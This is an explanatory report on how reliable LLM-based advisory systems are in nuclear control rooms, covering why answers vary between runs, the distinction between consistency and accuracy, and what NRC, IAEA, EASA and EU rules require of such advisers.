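# Reliability of AI decision support in safety-critical control rooms

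## Advisory AI in the control room and why its answers can vary

Decision support in a control room is any system that gives operators information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Advisory AI is an AI system that does this, leaving a person to decide and act. The newest decision support systems use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so operators can type questions and read answers in plain language.

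The reliability of advisory AI matters most where a wrong action can injure people, as in nuclear plants, power grids, air traffic control and chemical works. The system may answer the same question differently the second time. Its answer may be wrong, or be given with more confidence than is justified. Operators may follow an answer they should have checked, or ignore one that was right. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

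### The crew, the alarms and the handover

A small crew runs a nuclear reactor from one room around the clock. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text for inspectors, describes typical practice. A shift manager is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant. Under the manager, a unit supervisor is in charge of a single reactor and directs licensed operators, usually two. One of them watches the panels, makes routine adjustments and may not leave the controls until someone takes over. The other runs tests and handles anything that would distract the first. Unlicensed operators work outside the room, where they take readings and adjust equipment.

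The crew also includes a shift technical advisor, who need not hold an operator's licence. The NRC created this post after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident so that every crew would have someone with expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics to give an independent assessment when the plant behaves abnormally. For decades, then, control rooms have had a human advisor whose role is separate from operating the plant.

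The NRC followed in July 1983 with a rule on minimum crews, which requires two senior operators and two operators for a single running reactor. Applicants for some newer types of plant propose their own numbers and must support them with human-factors analyses, under regulations in the eCFR, the online US federal code. In April 1994, all the licensed operators at the H. B. Robinson plant left the controls area for only five to ten seconds while the reactor was at full power, and the NRC listed this as a violation in its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995). The technical advisor noticed and told the last operator to go back.

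Alarms and written procedures organise much of the crew's work. A control room has hundreds of alarm tiles. When a measurement crosses a preset value, its tile flashes and a horn sounds. Each alarm has a response procedure that lists the possible causes and the required actions. When an unexpected alarm sounds, the operator silences the horn, reports to the supervisor, takes any immediate action, looks for other alarms that arrived at the same moment, and then works through the procedure. One step in the procedure is to check whether the alarm is valid by reading redundant instruments, which are separate sensors that measure the same thing. After a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), alarms can arrive too fast for this routine, so the crew suspends it until the rate is manageable.

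The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-76, 2022) recommends that operators worldwide treat every alarm as correct unless other plant indications prove otherwise. When in doubt, they should stop and seek advice from the shift supervisor or safety engineer. If there is no time to understand what is happening, they should put the plant in a known safe condition.

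The guide is equally definite about shift handovers. The two crews should overlap, walk along the panels and read the logs and checklists together. The incoming crew should not take over until both sides are fully convinced that the right information has passed between them. Crews should not hand over during a transient, when plant conditions are changing quickly.

### Advice and automatic control

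A reactor protection system shuts down the reactor by itself when a measured value passes a defined limit. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023–2027, the NRC calls this automation because engineers wrote the rule in advance. In what the NRC calls an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Shutting down the reactor is a safety function, meaning that the safety case credits it with preventing or limiting an accident. Regulators apply their strictest rules to the software that performs such functions.

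The plan sets out a provisional scale from level 0, no AI, to level 4, full autonomy. Advisory AI covers levels 1 and 2. At level 1, the system offers guidance that would not affect plant safety or control. At level 2, its recommendations could affect them, but a human reviews each one and carries it out. From level 3 up, the machine decides and operates.

The practical difference between levels 2 and 3 depends on how well the operator checks the system's advice. Automation bias is the habit of following automated advice, or assuming all is well when the system raises no alert, without adequate checking. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen makes a level 2 system work much like a level 3 system, even though the software is unchanged.

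### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the cycle. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, the pick is a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. With *s* for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

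p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer has reached the words "the temperature rise is most likely", and that the next word can only be "real", at 60%, or "false", at 40%. If two people send this same input at temperature 1, they get opposite conclusions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the odds of "real" to the fifth power, from 1.5:1 to about 7.6:1. The model then produces "real" 88% of the time, and the two people get opposite conclusions about 21% of the time. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so once the model has produced "real", the sentences that follow will tend to give reasons for a real rise.

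The software's output can vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) illustrates such a near-tie with three possible answers at probabilities of 0.43, 0.425 and 0.145. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google described its outputs as mostly deterministic, Anthropic advised sampling several times to compare answers, and OpenAI recommended reducing the variation by fixing a seed, the number that starts the random draw.

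Temperature does not affect whether the most probable token is correct. If "real" is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the share of wrong answers from 60% to 88%.

The operator's question is only part of what the model processes. The prompt configuration is everything fixed around the question: system instructions, template, examples, sampling settings and retrieval settings. In retrieval, software first searches a store of documents, such as plant procedures or shift logs, and adds the passages it finds to the input. Retrieval is a second source of variation, separate from the random draw. If two operators type the same question but someone adds a log entry in between, the search may return different passages, and the model then works from a different text.

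### One question at shift turnover

The following case adapts one in *Non-Determinism*, an entry in the *Nuclear AI Wiki*, a reference site built on a series of six reports by Michael Hildebrandt (2026) of the Norwegian research institute IFE. In the original, two crews ask for an assessment of plant status. Here they ask about one coolant temperature reading, which has been creeping upwards near the end of a shift. The outgoing crew asks the advisory system whether the rise is real or an instrument fault, and the system answers that a drifting sensor is the likely cause. Nothing in the plant has changed when the incoming crew asks the same question minutes later, but the system now answers that the rise is probably real and that coolant flow needs checking.

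The case is plausible because the IAEA's guidance would have postponed the handover for a fast rise but might not for a slow drift. The crews can also settle the question without AI by reading the redundant sensors and treating the rise as real until those readings show otherwise. They at least know there is a question to settle because the two answers differ, and they would have had no such warning if both crews had read the same wrong answer.

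People would commonly say that the system in this story is "unreliable". That word covers at least six different properties.

| Term | Meaning | In the turnover case |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Identical input to an identical system always gives identical output | Two identical queries return the same text, letter for letter |
| Consistency | Answers agree in substance across runs or equivalent wordings, even if the words differ | Both crews read "instrument fault", however phrased |
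| Reproducibility | Someone can generate a past answer again later from the stored record | An investigator regenerates the outgoing crew's answer a month afterwards |
| Accuracy | The answer is right | The sensor really has drifted |
| Confidence calibration | Answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time | Of 100 diagnoses marked "90% sure", about 90 prove correct |
| Trust calibration | The operator's reliance matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | The crew checks harder on the kinds of fault that the system often gets wrong |

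In testing, a scenario is one distinct plant situation used as a test case, and a run is one answer generated for one input. Suppose the sensor has drifted, and engineers give this scenario to two systems, ten runs each. The first system returns the same paragraph every time, which wrongly gives a real rise in temperature as the cause. The second returns ten differently worded paragraphs, all of which correctly identify the sensor as the cause. A crew would want the second system, even though it fails any test of determinism.

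Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, introduced separate scores for how often all runs produce identical raw text and how often the answers extracted from that text all agree. In the data-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, outputs failed to match as text about 1% to 7% of the time, yet counted as equivalent in more than 99% of cases. A language model judged equivalence, and its judgments do not show whether the answers were correct. A control room may also need a stricter standard of equivalence, because the order of steps could matter in an emergency. For example, "check coolant flow, then call maintenance" and "call maintenance, then check coolant flow" contain the same advice in a different order.

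Even if a system is deterministic, an investigator may be unable to reproduce its answer a year later because the supplier has replaced the model or nobody kept the retrieved passages. For this reason, the Nuclear AI Wiki recommends logging the answers verbatim as well as the inputs. A saved answer shows what the crew read, but to find out how the system would have answered on another run, the investigator needs the same model and the full prompt configuration. A change such as replacing the model also calls for requalification, which means repeating defined tests before the system returns to use.

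Confidence calibration can only be measured across many answers, so neither crew can judge it from the single answer they received. In the invented example above, the model assigned probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, but random sampling gave each crew just one, with no sign of the model's uncertainty. Showing "60%" beside the answer would have helped only if such figures match how often such answers about plants are correct, which a token's probability doesn't guarantee.

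An answer's tone doesn't indicate whether it is correct either. The wiki's *Glossary* describes hallucination, fluent and confident output that is factually wrong, as reading identically to correct output. Operators who want to calibrate their trust have to learn from outcomes, or from a check that doesn't depend on the system. Such a check can easily lose its independence. If the technical advisor, whose job is to give an independent assessment, asks the same AI as the operators, the crew gets two opinions from one source. When a single shared defect makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

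### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence covers only some of these properties. Regulations and standards establish what a plant would have to demonstrate, but they don't show whether any system can meet those requirements. Repeated runs are easy to do and measure consistency well, but running the coolant question a thousand times tests only one scenario and reveals little about the system's answers on pump failures. Claims about accuracy or stated confidence need many scenarios with known answers, chosen to resemble those the plant will produce. Simulators can supply such scenarios, including accidents that no one would stage in a working reactor, to the extent that they reproduce the plant's behavior accurately.

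None of that measures how well people calibrate their trust. That requires experiments in which researchers give operators good and bad advice and record what they do with it. Much of this work comes from outside nuclear power, and how well it applies to nuclear control rooms depends on how closely the task, time pressure and training match. Records from working plants reflect the real conditions that experiments lack, but serious events are rare, and logs seldom show how often crews followed wrong advice without harm.

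## What nuclear and other safety rules ask of an AI adviser

There is no specific standard for an AI adviser in a nuclear control room, as the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) acknowledge in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). A company that wants to install such an adviser has to build its case from rules on protection software, control-room design and operator training, most of which predate language models. Those rules contain less about repeatable answers than people often suppose, and very little about how well an adviser's stated confidence should match its accuracy.

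### The regulators' four regions

The joint paper is useful as a sign of what the three agencies' reviewers would look for, but it isn't a rule either. According to its disclaimer, it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. If one agency accepts a use of AI, the others may still reject it.

The regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the system does without human involvement.

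| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3, such as tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

Advisory AI belongs in region 1 or region 3, because a person makes the decision. In region 3, someone can check the output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust checking process. In region 4, a person might in principle be able to check the output, but not soon enough.

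This emphasis on time means that an adviser's classification may depend on when operators consult it. In the turnover case, the crew had time to read the redundant sensors. If operators consult the same adviser during a fast transient, they may have to act before they can check its answer, and the system then has much in common with region 4. The regulators don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. A company would have to restrict when operators may consult the adviser, or show that they can check its answers in the time available.

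Even region 1 systems can affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and identifies tasks to cut. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip unnecessarily more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor and place another demand on the protection system.

The joint paper also includes a short example in which a company wants AI to help reactor operators make decisions. The regulators would expect the company to choose the most suitable existing standards and then do a gap analysis to find where a standard can't apply because of something peculiar to AI. For each gap, the company would propose a way to manage the remaining risk.

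Standards for control-room displays apply to an AI adviser's screen much as they do to any other. A standard that calls for testing software against its specification is harder to apply, because nobody can list every acceptable answer to every question. For the adviser that gave two answers to the coolant question, one conventional remedy would be a simple program that always shows the redundant sensor readings next to the adviser's diagnosis.

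The regulators favour remedies like this. They recommend the simplest technology that works, and they suggest using conventional software to limit what the AI can output, so that trust depends on the wider system. They do so because nobody has a method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. For most AI systems, they also consider it impossible to gain "any significant assurance" of safety from testing alone. Output limits work well when the AI produces a number, such as a valve position, that ordinary software can hold within a safe range, but less well for free text, because the software can't easily tell a dangerous sentence from a safe one.

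### Do nuclear software rules demand determinism?

The requirement that nuclear software be deterministic is a partly valid reason to keep language models out of protection systems, but it doesn't by itself exclude them from the whole control room. The common claim that it does confuses two meanings of "deterministic" and doesn't account for which equipment the rules cover.

In its guidance for reviewing reactor software, the NRC defines deterministic timing as a guaranteed maximum and minimum delay between a stimulus and the response. Such a guarantee makes sense for a reactor trip, which is useless if it comes late. The NRC (2015) also drafted a revision of its separate guidelines for reviewing the real-time performance of digital systems. Deterministic timing is different from determinism in the sense that identical input always gives identical output. A language model could return the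 same paragraph every time and still fail the timing definition because it had no guaranteed response time, and a program that picked its answers at random could meet the definition by always responding in exactly one second.

A protection system must respond to the same dangerous reading in the same way every time because it acts on a fixed limit, but an AI adviser answering an open question has no such limit to apply.

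People who make the claim usually have four documents in mind:

- **IEEE 603** contains the general criteria for nuclear safety systems. US regulations incorporate the 1991 edition, so it is binding. A central requirement is the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still do its job when any one component fails. As the NRC points out, the 1991 edition doesn't directly discuss digital systems and refers readers to a companion standard.
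- **IEEE 7-4.3.2** is that companion. The 2016 edition, which the IEEE (2016) now lists as superseded, sets minimum requirements for programmable devices "used as components of a safety system".
- **Regulatory Guide 1.152**, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*, explains how to satisfy the NRC's rules for such devices. In Revision 4, the NRC (2023) endorsed the 2016 IEEE standard with some exceptions. A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept, and a company may propose another.
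- **IEC 60880** is an international standard for software that performs category A functions, the ones most important to safety. A separate standard, IEC 62138, covers the less critical categories B and C, as the Slovenian standards body SIST (2019) explains in its catalogue entry.

All four concern equipment that performs safety functions, so an adviser that no safety function depends on is outside their mandatory scope. They give no reason to require it to produce identical text every time.

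The CNSC, ONR and NRC write that existing safety standards may apply to AI in all four regions, or at least serve as a starting point. Even when an AI system has no safety role, they want its developers to consider fault tolerance and software verification. Software below the top category can also face formal requirements under IEC 62138.

### When the safety analysis relies on an operator

Safety rules treat an AI adviser differently if it influences an operator action credited in the plant's safety analysis. Engineers credit an action when they assume that someone will carry it out in time, and rely on that assumption to show that the plant can survive an accident. For example, if they assume that operators will isolate a leaking steam generator within 30 minutes, an adviser that helps operators identify the leak affects whether that assumption holds.

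Under IEEE 603-1991, if a safety function depends on a manual action that no automatic control performs, the displays operators need for that action are part of the safety system. Designers must also minimise ambiguous indications that could confuse the operator. A company that had operators rely on the AI's diagnosis to decide when to isolate the steam generator would bring the adviser under the strict rules for safety systems. The two conflicting answers at shift turnover would be hard to defend under those rules.

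The easier course is to keep the qualified instruments and written procedures as the credited means and treat the adviser as an extra. The company would still have to show that crews can meet the time limit when the adviser is unavailable and when it is wrong. If crews normally isolate the leak in 18 minutes and a wrong diagnosis delays them by 15, they finish at 33 minutes and the safety analysis no longer holds, even though every safety system worked.

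The Nuclear AI Wiki's entry *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)* lists eight gaps in the agency's framework for AI advisers. The list comes from Hildebrandt's reports and isn't an NRC finding. One gap is the lack of a procedure for verifying and validating language models. Another is the lack of AI-specific parameters for human reliability analysis, the method engineers use to estimate the probability of operator error. Without these parameters, analysts have little basis for estimating how often operators who use an AI adviser would make errors, which is a practical problem for any plant whose safety analysis relies on operator actions.

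### Validating the crew and the adviser together

NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, is the NRC's main document on how companies should design a control room around its users. NRC reviewers use it to judge the whole design process, including how a company studies past operating experience, divides tasks between people and machines, and designs its training programme. It also emphasises important human actions, including those the safety analysis relies on. The joint paper's list of control-room standards includes NUREG-0700, the companion document on the design of displays and controls, but omits NUREG-0711.

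The most relevant part of NUREG-0711 is integrated system validation, a test of the people, procedures and equipment working together. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The company selects scenarios that represent the range of conditions at the plant, including equipment failures and accidents.
2. Crews who represent the plant's real operators work through them in a realistic simulator.
3. Evaluators measure how the plant and the crew perform, along with the crew's workload and their awareness of what is happening.
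4. They compare the results with acceptance criteria that they set beforehand.
5. The company investigates shortfalls, corrects the design where necessary and tests again.

This tests whether crews using the adviser keep the plant safe, which is what matters most. An accurate adviser could fail because operators waste time reading its answers, while a less accurate one could pass if crews reliably catch its mistakes.

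However, variable answers make validation results harder to interpret. Crews that run the same scenario see the same indications on an ordinary display, but they may see different advice from a language model. If the adviser gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, and eight crews each ask it once, there is about a 66% chance that none of them will see the dangerous answer (0.95 to the eighth power). The company could then pass the validation without learning how its operators handle bad advice. Evaluators can test this by planting wrong answers in some scenarios, but they would still need separate repeated runs to find out how often the adviser produces such answers on its own.

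### Trust, training and changes after approval

Operators have good reason to trust their existing instruments. The CNSC, ONR and NRC note that operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and usually notice a misbehaving instrument, for example by comparing it with another. Many AI systems give users little insight into how they reach an output. The regulators worry that operators may doubt everything such a system recommends, or come to assume that it is always right and stop monitoring it. An operator who stops monitoring the system is no longer an effective backup, so the main argument for allowing the adviser fails.

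The regulators suggest that AI systems may need displays that indicate uncertainty and alarms that warn of questionable performance. They also want companies to consider the monitoring work that AI creates for people. Training may have to cover how to identify AI failures, when and how to intervene, and how to bring the system back into use. The training should be adaptable as the AI changes. Companies should also consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for staff whose jobs AI supports.

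These suggestions fit the turnover case well. Trainees could practise with an adviser that sometimes misdiagnoses a real temperature rise as a sensor fault, and learn to read the redundant channels before accepting its diagnosis. But the regulators don't specify how closely displayed uncertainty should match actual error rates, or how many wrong answers a trainee should catch before qualifying. A company could technically follow the suggestion to display uncertainty by showing "90% sure" beside every answer, even if only 60% were right.

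A report about AI on the ONR site suggests that the operators' job could be harder still, because they may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose AI faults as the symptoms appear. It recommends using human-factors methods to help operators build appropriate trust, and analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself. Both recommendations are consistent with integrated system validation.

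A one-time approval is not enough, because both the plant and the AI can change. Data drift occurs when current plant data stops resembling the data the system was built on, as might happen after engineers replace a pump. Model drift occurs when the model no longer represents the process it was meant to describe. Retraining can correct these problems but can also introduce new biases. The three regulators warn that earlier confirmation of a system's performance "can quickly become obsolete", and they recommend continuous monitoring and careful configuration management, which means recording and controlling every version of a system.

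For a language model, configuration management would have to cover the model, its full prompt configuration and the documents it can retrieve. The joint paper doesn't specify which tests a company should repeat after each kind of change, so the company has to write its own requalification rules.

### The NRC's search for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a US contract research organisation, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC published the report in October 2024. According to the NRC, the study found the regulatory framework "generally sufficient", with some areas that could benefit from clarification.

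According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers checked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. "Sufficient" needs careful interpretation because a guide can be flexible enough to allow AI without explaining how to evaluate a language model. The researchers found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

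Most potential conflicts with existing rules arise where a rule assumes that a human performs an action that AI might take over. An AI adviser avoids many of these conflicts because it leaves the action to the operator, but this does not show whether operators will use its advice well.

The category closest to that problem is training and human factors. SwRI's researchers noted that AI could change the operator's role. They left open whether training should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to an operator. Both questions are about AI that runs equipment, so they don't help a crew decide whether to believe a diagnosis. Dennis (2025), *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a set of slides by an NRC data scientist, lists this category under "Miscellaneous".

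SwRI also recommended that the NRC develop guidance on fail-safe design and on systematic testing that covers rare events. A fail-safe system would detect inputs very different from the data its developers used, identify anomalous outputs (including hallucinations) and stop errors from spreading. An AI adviser designed this way might decline to answer when a plant condition is unlike anything in its tests.

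An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred guidance, ranging from desk guides for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, reliance on consensus AI standards and making no changes. Dennis also observed that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

### Where the NRC stood in late 2026

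In late 2026 the NRC still considered its framework broadly adequate and was working on guidance for particular uses. At a workshop on 15 September, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said that for AI at the plants it regulates, the agency needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, a revised strategy was due within months.

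The agency's more concrete work concerned condition monitoring, in which software tracks the health of equipment. In slides from May 2026, the NRC described basing scrutiny on four factors: the component's importance to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, the consequences of failure, and the maturity of the technology. By that reasoning, an adviser that finds a page in a manual would need less scrutiny than one that diagnoses a leak. In March, NRC staff and two national laboratories had also presented a draft report from a tabletop exercise on AI, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. An earlier session on that project dealt with machine learning for condition monitoring, so neither effort settles how to evaluate a conversational adviser.

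A similar international project, RegLab, brings regulators, plant operators and technology developers together to work through possible uses of AI before anyone deploys them, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in RegLab's first cycle studied AI for real-time plant monitoring.

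The NRC is also reconsidering its guidance on digital equipment in general. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, describes a draft that would remove language seen as a barrier to digital upgrades of reactor protection systems. This could make upgrades easier to introduce, but it wouldn't resolve how to validate a language model's answers. The agency is also replacing the term "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", after an executive order of 29 September 2026, though both terms refer to the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

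The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025 as report NR-T-1.26, covers the life cycle of AI systems from design to quality monitoring, with sections on human factors and explainability. It presents expert opinion, not a consensus of member states, so a company can use it to plan a system but can't cite it as proof of compliance.

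### Aviation, power grids and EU law

Aviation guidance covers some of what the nuclear texts lack. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its 2024 concept paper, part of the groundwork, set an objective that AI systems indicate how reliable their output is, based on measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty. In the same paper, EASA also expected developers to verify that a trained model is stable, so that small changes in the input don't cause disproportionate changes in the output. A crew may phrase the coolant question in several ways, so checking for this stability is more useful than demanding identical text. The 2025 specifications were proposals for consultation and imposed no duties at that stage.

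Power grids have strong rules on operator training but few specific to AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power grid. Its training standard, PER-005-2, requires grid companies to develop operator training systematically and to verify operators' abilities within six months of adding or changing a reliability-related task. An AI adviser that changed how operators carry out such a task could trigger this duty. NERC also has a white paper on AI in real-time system operations, but it is non-binding.

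The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on both repeatability and trust. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life cycle. A system can meet this requirement even if the wording of its answers varies. Providers must also state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, although operators couldn't judge from an overall accuracy figure whether to believe a particular answer. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

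These articles would apply to a control-room adviser if it counted as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and a component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. An adviser that diagnoses plant faults might qualify, but one that only searches old maintenance records probably wouldn't. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

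| Text | Legal force | Repeatability | Stated confidence | Testing | Operator training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 603-1991 | Binding in the US for safety systems | Safety functions must survive any single failure | No rule for AI confidence | Safety equipment must be testable | No rule on trusting AI |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, through Regulatory Guide 1.152 | Non-binding; one method the NRC accepts | Criteria for digital devices in safety systems | No rule for AI confidence | Software verification and validation | No rule on trusting AI |
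| IEC 60880 and IEC 62138 | Non-binding unless a regulator or licence imposes them | Requirements depend on safety category | No rule for AI confidence | Software verification and validation | No rule on trusting AI |
| NUREG-0711 | Non-binding review guidance | No rule for AI answers | No rule for AI confidence | Crews and equipment together in a simulator | Part of the design review |
| Joint CNSC, ONR and NRC paper | Non-binding | No required level | Displays may need to indicate uncertainty | Testing alone isn't enough for most AI | Identifying AI failures and intervening |
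| SwRI gap analysis | Non-binding | Detect anomalous outputs | No required level | Guidance needed on rare events | Scope left open |
| IAEA NR-T-1.26 | Non-binding expert opinion | No binding level | No binding level | Life-cycle and quality monitoring | Human-factors considerations |
| EASA's 2025 proposals and 2024 concept paper | Non-binding | Stable response to small input changes | Indicate reliability of output | Verify the trained model | Adapt training to AI |
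| NERC PER-005-2 | Binding for the grid companies it covers | No rule for AI answers | No rule for AI confidence | No AI-specific test | Verify skills within six months of a task change |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding for high-risk AI; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent accuracy and robustness | State accuracy metrics; no calibration level | Appropriate accuracy, with no fixed pass mark | Overseers must understand limits and automation bias |

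## Repeated-run tests of the same question

None of these rules sets a minimum for how often an AI adviser must give the same answer to the same question. Engineers can measure this consistency by sending one question many times, with everything else fixed, and counting the different answers. Even at temperature zero, where one might expect a single answer, there can be dozens, though engineers now understand the causes well enough to remove them in some set-ups.

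### Rounding, batches and near-ties

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, a common 64-bit format, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0. Numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart in this format, so adding 1 to −10^20 gives −10^20 again.

Language models usually run in coarser formats. BF16, a popular 16-bit format, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

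Temperature zero does nothing to fix the order of additions. On a shared server, an answer can change like this:

1. The server groups the operator's question with other questions that have arrived and processes them together as a batch, which makes better use of its graphics processors (GPUs).
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software picks a method of calculation to suit the batch. With a small batch it may split one long sum among several processor cores and combine their results, while with a large batch it may give each sum to a single core.
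4. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, so the scores for the next token differ slightly.
5. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can put the other one ahead, and the rest of the answer may then take a different course.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model's most likely token changed between runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

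*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation in answers to server load. The company's engineers calculated one row of a matrix multiplication by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed. When they repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, they got identical bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but users can't control what other users send.

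The load on a shared adviser might be heaviest just after a reactor trip, when several people consult it at once. Engineers who test the adviser on a lightly loaded server could therefore miss some of the answers a crew would get in an emergency.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model that anyone can download, at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

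All the texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was harmless. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the 80 texts contradicted each other on a fact. But in the coolant case, an equally small difference in scores could determine whether the answer is "real" or "false".

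The engineers then switched to batch-invariant calculation routines, which add up the numbers for a question in the same order regardless of how many other questions are in the batch. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds with the standard software to 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

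### Number formats and hardware

The order of additions also depends on the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Its answers to more than 90% of the problems in a maths test diverged at some point in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

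Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy on 30 competition problems was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger maths test, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

Output length varied far more for the reasoning models than for the others. A longer text has more places where a near-tie can occur, and Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to agree less across runs. This is some reason to ask an AI adviser for short answers, although the correlation doesn't prove that shortening answers would make them more consistent.

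Running a model in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needed 34% less memory than FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Another fix, from *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), adds less than 4% to response time in small batches but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Higher precision makes flips rarer, but ruling them out requires a fixed order of calculation. If a plant tests an adviser on one kind of GPU and installs it on another, the installed system is, strictly speaking, different from the one it tested.

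### Deterministic modes in serving software

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on batch-invariant routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each. One test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but in deterministic mode every test gave the same output in all 50 trials. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34%, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

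SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. If the user fixes the seed, the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can therefore choose the temperature that gives the best answers and still reproduce them exactly.

According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, vLLM doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default, and even with the right settings it does so only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Its batch invariance mode is still in beta, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models that the developers have tested. An earlier edition of that document listed Nvidia's H100 generation or newer as a requirement, while the current one includes older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. A plant that upgrades to get better support may be unable to reproduce its earlier answers.

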